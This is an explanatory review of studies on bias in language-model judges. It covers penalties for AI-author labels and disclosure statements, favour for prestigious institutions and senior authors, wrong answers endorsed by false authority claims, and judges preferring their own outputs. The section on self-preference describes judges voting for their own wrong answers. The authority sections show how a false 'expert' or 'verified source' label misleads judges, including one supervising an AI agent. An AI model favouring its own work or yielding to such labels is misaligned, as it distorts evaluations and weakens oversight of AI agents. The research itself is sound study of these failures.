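Every human name in this study was false, yet the judges still scored texts higher under human names, so they were not simply rewarding labels that matched the text. Argon also scored its own family's texts 0.16 points higher under its own family's name than under a rival's, while the other two judges showed almost no difference. The texts themselves mattered more than the names. Under the plain file name, Sol and Argon scored their own family's texts 0.34 and 0.55 points higher than their general strictness and the writers' general quality would predict, while Sonnet scored its family's texts 0.28 points lower.

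Current judges don't mark finely enough to shift every mark by a tenth of a point. In the first study, 76% of Sonnet's marks were 3.5, 4.5 or 5.8. An average loss of 0.12 could mean that about one reply in eight drops a whole point and the rest stay the same.

### A constant effect and one that depends on the document

As with "Chen" and "Sergey", the effects of AI names differ in direction between documents and partly cancel out in the averages. Sonnet scored the book extract 0.56 points lower under "Claude" than under the two rival names and the chess overview 0.49 points lower, but it scored the exam answer 0.75 points higher. The average difference across all four documents was only −0.10 points.

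Popov splits each label's effect into a constant part, which is its average over all the documents, and a part specific to each document. With chance variation removed, the share of the variance that is constant is:

constant share = variance of the constant parts ÷ (variance of the constant parts + variance of the specific parts)

If "Claude" cost every document 0.1 points, and every other name also had a fixed effect, the share would be 100%. If each name helped some documents and hurt others equally, it would be zero. The results, with 95% intervals, were:

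| Judge | Four human-written documents | 90 AI-written texts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 57% (51 to 95) | 64% (59 to 70) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 19% (10 to 88) | 18% (13 to 26) |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 62% (53 to 92) | 63% (58 to 69) |

Four documents were too few to estimate the shares precisely, as the wide intervals show, but the larger study gave nearly the same values. The shares cover differences among all the file names, including the plain one, not only the gap between humans and AIs.

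A journal could measure the constant part of the labels' effect once and adjust every mark by that amount. This would remove about three fifths of the variance the labels cause with Sol or Argon, but less than a fifth with Sonnet, because the same name may raise one manuscript's mark and lower the next one's. Popov doesn't identify what makes the effect differ between documents, so the part specific to each document can't yet be predicted.

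### Statements of how much the AI did

A file name such as "Document_from_Claude.md" doesn't show whether Claude wrote the document, corrected its grammar or only converted the file. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) used much more explicit cues. They took 150 papers submitted to ICLR 2027, a machine learning conference that requires authors to describe their use of AI, and replaced only that description. The new descriptions ranged from no AI use, to help with writing, code or research, to a research agent that ran the experiments while the authors reviewed each step, to a paper "written entirely by generative AI tools".

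Six AI reviewers produced 23,652 reviews. They included Sonnet 5.5 and Argon, which Popov also tested, and Jev, a model that returns a probability for each possible rating instead of text. Help with writing, code or research made no significant difference to scores, with average changes between −0.07 and +0.13 points out of ten. The research agent significantly lowered scores from Jev, Sonnet and Argon, by up to 0.48 points. Every reviewer gave a lower score to the paper that AI had written entirely, by 0.22 to 4.12 points.

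*Penalizing Transparency?* (Cheong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) had earlier tested a line disclosing AI help on a news article. According to Leysen and colleagues, the line slightly lowered ratings from both people and two language models. Together these results suggest that judges react more to AI as the author than to AI as an assistant, much as Rospocher and colleagues' judges treated joint work almost like human work when rating beauty. However, Leysen and colleagues used only one wording per level. Of their statements describing AI use, only the one about the AI author had nobody taking responsibility for the content, and the reviewers may have been reacting partly to that.

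When they also named the agent, Jev's average rating fell by 0.73 points for ChatGPT, 0.32 for Claude and 0.31 for Gemini. This does not repeat Saraf and colleagues' finding that the name "Gemini" did poorly.

### The sizes on one scale

Dividing each shift in score by the difference between the scale's highest and lowest marks, then multiplying by ten, makes results from different questionnaires comparable. On a scale from 1 to 7, for instance, a loss of 0.42 becomes 0.42 ÷ 6 × 10 = 0.7 points out of ten. The ranges below show how the shifts vary across judges, and across answer formats where a study used several.

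| Study | Comparison | Shift, points in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Rospocher and colleagues, nine questions on appeal | "AI" against "Human" | −1.1 to −0.1 |
| Rospocher and colleagues, prize question | "AI" against "Human" | −4.1 to −0.8 |
| Saraf and colleagues, ratings | Largest shift between labelling conditions | 1.2 |
| Popov, human-written documents | AI names against "Sergey" and "Chen" | −0.22 to +0.03 |
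| Popov, AI-written texts | AI names against three human names | −0.13 to −0.11 |
| Leysen and colleagues | Research agent against no AI | −0.48 to +0.03 |
| Leysen and colleagues | AI author against no AI | −4.12 to −0.22 |

Popov describes the file-name effects as small beside the 12 points in a hundred (1.2 in ten) that Saraf and colleagues found, but this compares Popov's averages with their maximum. Popov's largest gap between two names on a single document was 0.85 points, with Sonnet on the book extract. The difference between the studies is much smaller when 0.85 is compared with 1.2, though the two maxima still don't measure quite the same thing.

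Haverals and Martin's results don't fit in the table because they are percentages of choices, which no fixed rule converts into marks. A rough calculation can still show whether the results are compatible. Suppose one of Popov's judges marks two texts, one under a human name and one under an AI name, that would get the same average mark if both had the same name. Suppose also that the AI name lowers the mark by as much as in the second study, and that marks vary between runs as much as in the first. With Argon, the text with the human name would get the higher mark about 63% of the time. Swapping the names would reduce that text's share to 37%, a shift of 26 or 27 points. The same calculation gives a shift of about 21 points for Sonnet and 39 for Sol.

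These figures are close to the 25.8 and 34.3 points that Haverals and Martin measured. A shift of a tenth of a point in current models' scores and of a third of older models' choices may therefore reflect a similar sensitivity to the label. The calculation depends heavily on the texts being equally good. If one deserved a full point more than the other, the labels would almost never change which scored higher.

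Leysen and colleagues simulated how such shifts affect decisions at a conference that accepts the 27.4% of papers rated highest by a single AI reviewer. They then changed the statement on one accepted paper at a time from "no AI" to one naming the research agent. When Sonnet gave only a rating, the change lowered it by 0.19 points on average. The share of accepted papers that were then rejected was 18 percentage points higher than it would have been after a second review with the statement unchanged (95% interval 7 to 33).

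### Are newer models less biased?

Despite Popov's small averages, newer judges do not seem to be consistently less biased against AI authorship than older ones. Effects range from almost none to large in both groups. Sonnet 5.5 and Argon took off only 0.12 and 0.13 points for an AI file name, but they took off more for a statement in the paper that AI had written it: 0.27 to 0.37 points for Sonnet and 0.43 to 0.52 for Argon. Gemini 3.8 Flash, also a recent model, gave the largest penalty for an AI author in the table, 4.12 points. GPT-4o mini, released in 2024, took off an average of only 0.1 points on Rospocher and colleagues' questions about appeal.

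There is clearer evidence that the answer format matters, because some studies changed it while keeping the judge and the work the same. Gemini 3.8 Flash took off 4.12 points for the AI author when it gave only a rating, but 0.51 when it wrote a review first. GPT-4o mini's gap was 0.1 points when it rated appeal and 1.7 on the prize question. With Jev, the effect depended on how the researchers calculated a rating from the same answers. The agent statement lowered its most likely rating by 0.11 points and its probability-weighted average rating by 0.44. In the simulated conference, using the average instead of the most likely rating raised the extra rejections from 13 percentage points to 77.

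The effect of a file name may also depend on how the judge receives the text. In Popov's small side test with Sonnet, the file name "Claude" raised the exam answer's mark when the test ran through the original service but lowered it when Sonnet opened a real file. The instructions and tools also differed between the two setups, so it is unclear which change reversed the effect.

The subject may also matter, since judges might associate AI authorship with quality more strongly in literature than in a report on Welsh property. But the literary studies also used older judges and plainer labels than Popov, so the subject, the judges or the labels could explain their larger effects. To separate these explanations, a study would need to give older and current models the same texts with the same labels, and collect both marks and choices. None of these studies did that, so they can't establish whether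 the bias has shrunk.

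## Do expertise, seniority and prestige sway judges?

In tests based on peer review, most of a judge's marks stay the same whatever the author's standing. When a mark does change, it usually rises for a senior author or a famous university and falls for a student or a little-known university. Claims of authority attached to a wrong answer have much larger effects. Peer review, in which researchers assess one another's papers before publication, suits these tests because the names and institutions on a paper can be changed without altering its text.

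### Famous and little-known universities

In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024, ten papers from PNAS, a leading American science journal. They paired each paper with every combination of 40 invented authors and four real universities: Harvard, Stanford and a much less prestigious public university from each of their states. Five separate prompts asked for an editor's score out of 100, an editor's decision on whether to reject the paper without review, a reviewer's score, a list of comments and a reviewer's recommendation. Each combination ran 50 times per prompt. Including a small blind condition, the experiment produced 402,500 replies.

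GPT-4o mini correctly named who wrote six of the ten papers, although the journal had published them after the model's training data ended. Earlier drafts and news coverage were probably in the training data. Before testing for bias, Howell and colleagues altered the titles and abstracts until the model could no longer identify any author.

The less prestigious universities lowered the editor's score by 1.0% and the reviewer's by 0.6%. A 1% drop is at most one point on a 100-point scale, or 0.1 points on a ten-point scale. An AI file name lowered scores by about the same amount in Popov's audit. The editor's score fell in every field, by 0.5% in the physical sciences, 1.1% in biology and 1.7% in the social sciences, and these results remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

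The evidence that prestige changes decisions is weaker. The reviewer recommended rejection for 7.2% of papers from the less prestigious universities, compared with 6.7% overall, a difference that was only just statistically significant. The editor's rejection rate stayed at almost exactly 10%. This could be because the model rejected one of the ten papers nearly every time and the others almost never, which would have left prestige little chance to change a decision. Howell and colleagues point out that all ten papers had already passed review at a selective journal, so prestige might matter more for papers closer to the borderline.

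The authors' apparent gender and race changed average outcomes by at most 0.3%, but the effect of gender depended on the university's prestige. Relative to men, women received more recommendations to reject at the less prestigious universities than at the famous ones, a difference of 1.6 percentage points.

Naming an author at all seems to have helped more than prestige did. The reviewer recommended rejection 1.7 percentage points less often when the prompt named an author, and even papers from the less prestigious universities did slightly better than papers with no author. Popov's judges also scored a file higher when it had a human name than when it had no name. But the blind arm had only 500 replies per prompt, so 1.7 points amounts to eight or nine recommendations. The audit also had no placebo label, so adding some other line to the prompt might have had the same effect.

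Human reviewers favour famous institutions too. Howell and colleagues cite a randomised trial at an economics journal in which hiding the authors' names reduced acceptances for authors from top-ranked institutions. Howell and colleagues did not give their own ten papers to human reviewers, so they can't say whether GPT-4o mini's bias is larger or smaller than a person's.

### Professors and undergraduates

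*Justice in Judgment* (Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, 2025) used more papers and more judges. The researchers asked nine models, all now old, to rate 252 ICLR conference submissions from 1 to 10. Half of the submissions had been accepted and half rejected. The prompt named one author, and the researchers changed one detail about that author at a time.

They tested three status cues. For institutions, they compared eight highly ranked ones, such as MIT and ETH Zurich, with eight lower-ranked ones, such as the University of Lagos and Savannah State University. For seniority, they described the author as either a senior researcher who leads a group or an undergraduate. For publication record, they credited the author with either 100 papers at top venues or none. Averaging their published results over the nine models gives:

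| Status cue | Higher status got the higher rating | Same rating | Lower status got the higher rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institution | 13% | 81% | 6% |
| Seniority | 22% | 74% | 4% |
| Publication record | 26% | 71% | 3% |

An undergraduate usually got the same rating as a senior researcher for the same paper. When the ratings differed, the senior researcher got the higher one more than five times as often as the undergraduate. The models varied widely. Depending on the papers and the author's institution, Llama 3.1 70B gave the two authors the same rating 90% to 97% of the time, while Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite did so 48% to 57% of the time. The seniority and publication percentages are all consistent with groups of 63 papers, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

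The last column roughly shows how often a rating changes for reasons unrelated to status. One small DeepSeek model rated the highly ranked institution higher in about 14% of comparisons and the lower-ranked one higher in about 10%. Most of these differences cancel out, so only the gap of about four percentage points is evidence of a preference for prestige.

Macharla Vasu and colleagues call a judge's most likely whole-number rating its hard rating, and the probability-weighted average its soft rating. The soft rating can shift slightly while the hard rating stays the same, so a tie in hard ratings can hide a small preference. For accepted papers, Llama 3.1 70B's hard ratings tied in 97.2% of comparisons between institutions, while its soft ratings favoured the highly ranked institution in 56.8% and the lower-ranked one in 27.7%. The researchers interpret this as a bias that training has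 masked. The soft ratings certainly show a more consistent preference than the hard ratings do, but a difference of 0.01 is enough to win a soft comparison, so these percentages don't measure how large the preference is.

To test how the shifts in ratings would affect decisions, the researchers set an acceptance line for each of four models so that 31.7% of papers, the conference's real acceptance rate, passed when no author was named. With Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, naming a lower-ranked institution pushed 17.5% of accepted papers below the line, while naming a highly ranked one pushed 10.3% below it. Among rejected papers, 10.3% rose above the line with a lower-ranked institution and 16.7% with a highly ranked one. Across the four models, the institution's rank changed these shares by 2 to 7 percentage points. Many of the other changes seem to come from naming any author, since even a highly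 ranked institution led to some rejections.

Unlike some other studies, *Evaluation of large language models for peer review in transplantation research* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found little sign that open-source models prefer prestigious institutions.

### Weak CVs and famous names

In *Robustness and authorship bias of large language models in scientific abstracts scoring*, Sajeva and Merialdo (2026) tried to separate the penalty for low status from the bonus for high status, using four judges from 2023 and 2024. They had a language model write an impressive CV and an unimpressive one for the first author of each of 500 abstracts, then compared the judges' scores with each CV to their scores without one. They also compared scores for another 1,000 abstracts with and without the names of famous researchers attached.

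The unimpressive CVs had the most consistent effect. They lowered scores from every judge except Llama 3 8B, the smallest, which showed no significant overall change. Famous names raised scores, but less consistently. The impressive CVs made no significant difference with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Mixtral.

These results suggest that low status lowers scores more than high status raises them, but the scale may be part of the reason. Judges rated ten qualities from 1 to 5, and many abstracts already had the maximum on several of them, so an impressive CV couldn't raise those scores but an unimpressive one could still lower them.

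Sajeva and Merialdo tried to get around this in their detailed analysis by checking whether marks rose among the lowest-scoring tenth of abstracts and fell among the highest-scoring tenth. But if adding any CV changes marks a little in both directions, abstracts chosen for low marks will tend to rise and those chosen for high marks will tend to fall, whatever the CV contains. Adding a neutral CV as a placebo would have shown how much of the change came from the CVs' contents.

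### A person from China

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, tested how an author's stated nationality affects models' ratings of short statements. Four models (o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) wrote statements on 24 disputed topics, such as vaccine mandates and climate policy. The same models then rated how far they agreed with each statement, which was shown either with no source or with one such as "a person from China". According to the University of Zurich (UZH) in *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, this produced 192,000 ratings. When no source was given, the models' ratings agreed with one another more than 90% of the time.

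All four models, including the one from the Chinese company DeepSeek, agreed less with the same text when the prompt attributed it to a person from China. For DeepSeek's model, agreement fell by as much as 75% on statements about Taiwan's sovereignty, but this is the extreme case and does not show the usual size of the effect.

The Taiwan example also differs from marking a paper. UZH attributes the drop to the model expecting a Chinese person to hold a different view. A model might treat a statement in favour of Taiwan's sovereignty as possibly insincere if it seems out of character for its author. That is still a poor reason to disagree with the argument, but a paper on machine learning is less likely to prompt the same reaction.

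Chinese authors did much better in the peer-review audits. Macharla Vasu and colleagues included Peking University and Tsinghua University among their highly ranked institutions and paired them with Chinese names. With Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, the judge most sensitive to institutions, an institution's rank mattered far more than its country. Peking won 25.7% of its comparisons with lower-ranked institutions and Tsinghua won 24.0%, while the other six highly ranked institutions won 25.1% to 27.7%. Henan University, a lower-ranked Chinese institution, won 8.0% of its comparisons with the highly ranked group, close to the 8.6% for a lower-ranked university in Texas.

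Chinese names also had little effect in other audits. Howell and colleagues merged their Chinese, Indian and Asian American names into one group because the results varied so little. In Popov's test of current models, files named "Chen" scored on average at most about 0.06 points out of ten below files named "Sergey". These results don't establish that the bias found in 2025 has faded, since a surname is a weaker cue than a stated nationality and none of these audits covered politics. Repeating the 2025 statements on current models would be a fairer test.

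A judge's scores can also vary with an author's country even when the prompt doesn't mention it. *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (2026) cites earlier work that found this for the first author's country. *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* (2026) describes a similar pattern in ChatGPT's scores for papers from a British national research assessment, but notes that some countries invest more in research. Papers from those countries may be better, and only an audit that keeps the text fixed can rule that out.

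### Claims of authority

An expert can also endorse an answer that someone else wrote. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, added claims of authority to wrong answers and asked five judges to choose the right one. Some questions came from exams and had ten possible answers. Others were pairs of replies, one of which people had already marked as better. These are the averages over the five judges:

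| Material | Change in accuracy | Verdicts that stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | −14 points | 56% |
| Chemistry | −16 points | 44% |
| History | −17 points | 65% |
| Psychology | −11 points | 74% |
| Four sets of paired replies | −1 to +8 points | 86% to 92% |

The claims misled judges on exam questions but did little harm when judges compared replies. The change in accuracy is a better measure here than the share of verdicts that changed, because many verdicts also changed for other reasons. For example, in a separate test, the prompt included a statement that most people favoured a wrong answer. GPT-4o's accuracy in mathematics rose by one point, yet 37% of its verdicts changed.

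The study included two reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, and compared each with an ordinary model from the same family. When given a false claim of authority, DeepSeek-R1 lost 3 points of accuracy in mathematics and 13 in chemistry, while DeepSeek-V3 lost 27 and 31. The two lost about the same in history and psychology. The other reasoning model, built from Llama 3.3, lost less than ordinary Llama 3.3 in chemistry but more in the other three subjects. Reasoning therefore doesn't reliably protect a judge from such claims. R1 may have resisted them in mathematics because it could work out the answers; it got 94% right when no claim was made.

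Newer models can still be very sensitive to authority. *Authority Bias in Language Models*, from September 2026, used trivia questions that models had already answered correctly. A note that attributed a wrong answer to "the verified source" changed between 45% and 88% of those answers in seven of eight models, including GPT-5.4 but not Gemini 3.1 Pro. In five open-weight models, the researchers also varied how authoritative the note sounded. A tentative suggestion changed the fewest answers in every model and a verified source the most, although two wordings in between did not always rank in order of authority.

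The effect also depended on who made the claim. In most models, claims attributed to a verified source changed more answers than claims from a user who said they were an expert in the subject. The models were answering questions rather than grading work, so the percentages don't apply directly to judges. But a judge that checks facts also has to decide what is true, so a confident note could mislead it in the same way.

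### Is status evidence?

A judge can reasonably take an author's status into account. Experts make fewer mistakes than novices on average, so a judge that can't check everything might make better predictions if it knows who wrote the work. *Pub-Guard-LLM* (2025), which is about detecting retracted medical articles, uses status this way by adding information about the authors' citation records and the reputations of their institutions and journals. It acknowledges that this can both improve predictions and introduce bias.

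Take the patch for the web shop's discount code. Suppose that experts' patches are right 80% of the time and novices' 60%. The judge reads the nine lines and finds something suspicious that is four times as common in wrong patches as in right ones. Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence, gives:

odds after reading = odds before reading × (chance of this finding in a right patch ÷ chance of it in a wrong patch)

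The fraction is 1/4, so the judge divides the odds by four whoever wrote the patch:

| Author | Chance of being right before reading | Odds before | Odds after | Chance after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 80% | 4 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Novice | 60% | 1.5 to 1 | 0.375 to 1 | 27% |

The same nine lines have a 50% chance of being right if an expert wrote them and a 27% chance if a novice did. This calculation is correct, and a judge that isn't told who wrote the lines lacks information that could improve its estimate.

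The author's status matters less when the judge has better evidence of its own. If the patch instead passed tests that multiplied its odds of being right by 100, its chance of being right would be 99.8% from the expert and 99.3% from the novice, so a judge that could run those tests would have little reason to consider the author.

Howell and colleagues reply that the papers in their audit were identical, so the university's name gave no information about their quality. This is true of the audit, but the model received one copy at a time, with nothing to indicate that the researchers had invented the author. Universities do differ in the average quality of their papers, so the audit alone can't show that using the name was unreasonable, though there are better reasons to be wary of status.

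The label may be false. Anyone who can edit a prompt, a file name or a code comment can write "expert", and novices have the most to gain from doing so. Suppose half the patches labelled as experts' come from novices. Then only 70% of patches with that label are right, and after the suspicious finding, the chance that such a patch is right falls to 37% instead of 50%. If every novice used the label, it would not help tell experts from novices, and a judge that kept giving it the same weight would approve too many bad patches.

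A judge that gives weight to status also needs accurate assumptions about it, and a model's assumptions can be badly wrong. Howell and colleagues had another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano, write 8,000 CVs for their invented authors. It gave tenure, a permanent academic post, far more often to authors at Harvard and Stanford, although tenure is more common at less research-intensive institutions. It also gave tenure to 31.1% of the women and 54.6% of the men, while the real figures for full-time teaching staff in the United States are 40.8% and 53.7%. This model did not do the judging, and tenure is not the same as the quality of a paper, but these errors are a reason to check a judge's assumptions about status before relying on them.

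Even accurate records can mislead if earlier judges helped create them. If the 80% and 60% are the shares of patches that reviewers approved, and those reviewers favoured experts, some of the difference is due to their bias. Using the difference as evidence would pass that bias on to new authors. This problem is hard to avoid in science, where prestige brings resources and recognition that help researchers gain more prestige.

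Finally, a later stage of review may count the author's status a second time. Suppose a manager receives the judge's estimates of 50% and 27%, assumes they reflect only the code, and then adjusts for the authors' records. The expert's odds become 1 × 4, or 4 to 1, and the novice's become 0.375 × 1.5, or about 0.56 to 1. The estimates are now 80% and 36%, which returns the expert's patch to its estimate before the judge found anything suspicious. A similar mistake can occur when a judge that supervises an AI agent sees an expert's endorsement of the agent's work. If the judge had been blind to authorship and had reported only that its finding divides the odds by four, the manager could have added each author's record once and reached the correct 50% and 27%.

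## Do judges favour their own work when no author is named?

Some judges do, but the average preference is much smaller than the first studies suggested. Suppose a judge built on Claude compares its own discount patch with Gemini's, and the prompt names neither author. The judge may choose its own patch because that patch is better, because it can't tell which works, or because its own model wrote it. Only the last is a bias. Once researchers control for the other two, the average preference shrinks to a few percentage points, though some judges still favour or disfavour their own work by more than 20 points.

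### Recognition or familiarity?

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, proposed that judges favour their own text because they recognise it. The researchers had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 summarise news articles from two collections of 1,000 each, then showed each model one of its own summaries beside one by another model or a person. The model had to choose the better summary in one test and identify its own in another. All three tended to prefer their own summaries, and GPT-4 identified its own 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

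Next, the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to identify their own summaries. After training on examples from 500 articles, both models did so more than 90% of the time. The better a version recognised its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them, and the relationship was nearly linear.

This pattern fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. As a check, Panickssery and colleagues trained other versions on unrelated tasks, such as comparing vowel counts, and these fell on the same line. They take this as evidence that the training had not distorted the relationship, but add that the tools needed to prove a cause by examining the inside of a model did not yet exist. The choices were also unstable. When the two summaries changed places, Llama 2 reversed 89% of its choices and GPT-4 reversed 25%. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) cites other work, by Davidson,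 Bai and their colleagues, that found no consistent self-recognition across ten models.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, offered a simpler explanation: judges favour text they find predictable. The usual measure is perplexity, which comes from the probability p that a model gives to each of the N words in a text, given the words before it:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p)

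A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as uncertain about each word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, because models tend to write words to which they assign high probability. A judge that favours low-perplexity text could therefore favour its own without recognising it, and would favour someone else's text just as much if it were equally predictable.

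To test this, the researchers used Chatbot Arena, a collection of 33,000 conversations in which people had compared two models' replies. Of the six judges for which they could measure perplexity, five tended to choose the reply with lower perplexity, meaning the one more predictable to the judge, and four of them did so more strongly than people. When the difference in perplexity was the same, it made little difference to most judges whether they had written one of the replies.

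That result supports familiarity over recognition, but it leaves out GPT-4, the judge with the strongest self-preference, because the researchers couldn't obtain its perplexities. The two explanations are also hard to separate, since a model could recognise its own text by its low perplexity.

### When a judge is right to prefer itself

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, use a formula to separate bias from the preference that a judge's better answers deserve:

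Bias = (1 − Acc)·ILSP − Acc·(1 − LSP)

- Acc is the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer really is better, according to an outside check such as a test suite.
- LSP, or legitimate self-preference, is the average probability that the judge votes for its own answer when that answer is better.
- ILSP, or illegitimate self-preference, is the same probability when the other answer is better. It measures harmful self-preference.
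- Bias is the share of votes the judge gives its own answers minus the share they deserve.

For example, suppose a judge has an Acc of 0.66, an ILSP of 0.40 and an LSP of 0.90. The first term, the credit it wrongly gives its own answers, is 0.34 × 0.40 = 0.136. The second, the credit it wrongly withholds from them, is 0.66 × 0.10 = 0.066. The bias is the difference, 0.07. In 100 comparisons, this judge would vote for its own answers about 73 times, when they deserved to win 66 times. The raw figure of 73% therefore makes its favouritism look stronger than it is, because only 7 points are excess.

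Even those 7 points may have nothing to do with authorship. Suppose a judge makes the wrong choice a quarter of the time, whoever wrote the answers. If its own answers are better in 66% of comparisons, its measured bias is 0.34 × 0.25 − 0.66 × 0.25 = −0.08. If they are better in only 34%, the measured bias is +0.08. The same error rate therefore makes a strong model appear biased against its own answers and a weak model appear biased towards them.

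The choice of measure can also change the result greatly. Wataoka and colleagues reported a bias of 0.520 for GPT-4, which is the difference between two agreement rates. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its reply, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one. In the formula's terms, LSP is 0.945 and ILSP is 0.575. But because people preferred GPT-4's reply in 1,960 of the 2,238 comparisons, the formula gives a bias of only 0.02. GPT-4 chose its own replies 89.9% of the time, and people chose them 87.6% of the time. The 0.02 matters most to someone ranking models by win rate, but a writer whose better reply is about to be judged by GPT-4 against its own would care more about the 57.5% chance of losing.

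Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used mathematics, factual questions and code because the answers could be checked. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models. Judges that were better at a task chose their own answers more often, and those choices were usually correct. On mathematics problems that only one of the two models had solved, the largest Qwen and Llama judges were right about 95% to 97% of the time when they chose their own answer. On code and factual questions, they were right 81% to 89% of the time.

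When strong judges were wrong, however, they tended to stick with their own answers. When Qwen2.5-72B got a mathematics problem wrong and the other model got it right, Qwen still chose its own answer 86% of the time. On factual questions, the figure was 73%. Such cases are rare for a strong model, so these figures are imprecise. Chen, Wei and colleagues also gave every rival equal weight, so a few cases against a weak rival could count as much as many cases against a stronger one. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the mathematics test, they had only 20 such cases for this judge, and their figure was 54%.

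Open-ended requests have no answer key, so Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, had three other language models choose the better reply and used the majority as a "gold" judgment. The bias in the formula above is the win rate that the judge gave its own replies minus the gold win rate. For example, Qwen2.5-72B slightly underrated its own replies against those of Llama 3.1 70B, giving them a win rate of 52.3% when the gold win rate was 54.5%. Llama gave Qwen's replies 50.0%, so comparing only the two models' judgments would suggest that Qwen favoured itself. The gold judgments are only a rough standard, since they agreed with human choices on 74 of 100 pairs.

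By this measure, the smallest judges were by far the most biased. The excess was 41.7 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 2.1 for Qwen2.5-14B. This is compatible with the finding that strong judges defend their mistakes more often. A strong model can have a high ILSP and still a small overall bias, because it makes few mistakes to defend. The 41.7 points also have a less interesting explanation, which can be identified only with another control.

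### Swapping in another model's wrong answer

A judge that got a question wrong may also be unable to tell which answer is right. It will then often vote for its own wrong answer, even if it has no preference for its own work. Roytburg and colleagues measured how often this happens by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer and comparing the votes.

Suppose Claude's discount patch fails its tests and Gemini's passes. The judge, built on Claude, gives Claude's patch a 40% chance of being the better one. The researchers then look for a third model whose patch also failed, and have the judge compare that patch with Gemini's. If the judge gives the third model's patch 35%, only 5 of the original 40 points can be due to self-preference. In symbols, for each question:

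difference = P(vote for the judge's own losing answer) − P(vote for another model's losing answer)

The rival answer is the same both times, and the researchers average over all the suitable substitutes they can find. They applied this control to the data or methods of four earlier studies, including those by Panickssery and by both groups led by a Chen, for a total of 37,448 evaluation pairs. Some of the results were as follows, with the third column worked out by subtraction:

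| Judge and task | Vote for its own losing answer | Vote for another's losing answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, general requests (AlpacaEval) | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reading comprehension (QuALITY) | 33.5% | 41.1% | −7.6 |
| Llama-4-Scout, reading comprehension (QuALITY) | 35.3% | 28.8% | +6.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B, general requests (AlpacaEval) | 43.5% | 20.6% | +22.9 |
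| Llama 3.3 70B, factual questions (MMLU) | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
| GPT-4, news summaries (XSUM) | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 |

Qwen2.5-0.5B voted almost at random, regardless of who had written the losing reply. That probably accounts for most of its 41.7-point excess in *Beyond the Surface*, which used the same kind of requests and the same rival, Llama 3.1 70B. Llama-4-Scout still slightly preferred its own answers, while Gemma-2-9B still strongly preferred its own and was more than twice as likely to vote for its own losing replies as for other models'.

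GPT-4's result on news summaries reverses the original finding, but the true reversal is probably smaller. The substitute summaries came from newer models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B. The method ensures that each substitute also lost to the rival's summary, but not that it was as bad as GPT-4's own, so GPT-4 may have been comparing the rival's summaries with better ones than its own.

In the paper's published results, uncertainty about the answers accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference across 50 combinations of judge and task, excluding the news summaries. That leaves 10.4%, but the average counts judges that disfavoured their own answers as reductions of more than 100%. Capping those reductions at 100% would leave about 15%. With the news summaries included, 28 of 54 combinations still showed a statistically significant preference for the judge's own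 answers.

Part of that remainder may come from the judge repeating its own mistake. If a judge calculates that an answer is 12 when it is really 15, it will probably approve of any solution that arrives at 12, which favours its own over a substitute that might arrive at 9. Roytburg and colleagues tested this by using only substitutes with the same wrong answer as the judge's. Eight of eleven judges then showed no preference for their own answers, averaged over mathematics, code and factual questions. The exceptions were three large models, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B, which favoured their own answers by 13, 12 and 8 points. Agreement with the final answer can't fully explain their preference, though they may still have found their own reasoning more familiar.

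Thinking before the verdict does not reliably reduce harmful self-preference. Chen, Wei and colleagues reported that it did, but the results were mixed once Roytburg and colleagues added their control. The difference fell from 23.3 to 9.7 points for Llama 3.3 70B on factual questions, but rose from −2.8 to 18.4 for Qwen2.5-14B on mathematics.

### Replies of equal quality

Another approach compares only replies that are about equally good. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 20 models answer 100 general requests. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were not among the 20, marked every reply from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.25. Two replies counted as equal if their average marks differed by no more than 0.25.

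Each model then judged its own replies against equal ones, with each pair shown in both orders. The researchers measured how often the model chose its own reply both times. They then subtracted a baseline, which was how often the same model chose a designated reply both times in equal pairs written by other models. LongCat-Flash-Chat, for instance, chose its own reply in 74.1% of pairs against a baseline of 43.4%, a preference of 30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19.3% against a baseline of 42.2%, a preference of −22.9 points.

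Eight models favoured their own replies, nine disfavoured them and three showed little preference either way. The average across all 20 was only about +1.7 points. Even models from the same developer differed, with DeepSeek-V3.2 favouring its own replies by 22.6 points and DeepSeek-R1 disfavouring its own by 9.7.

A judge can score near zero without being fair. Llama 3.2 3B scored −0.1, but its choices depended on the position of the replies. It chose the same reply in both orders so rarely that it had almost no consistent preferences to measure.

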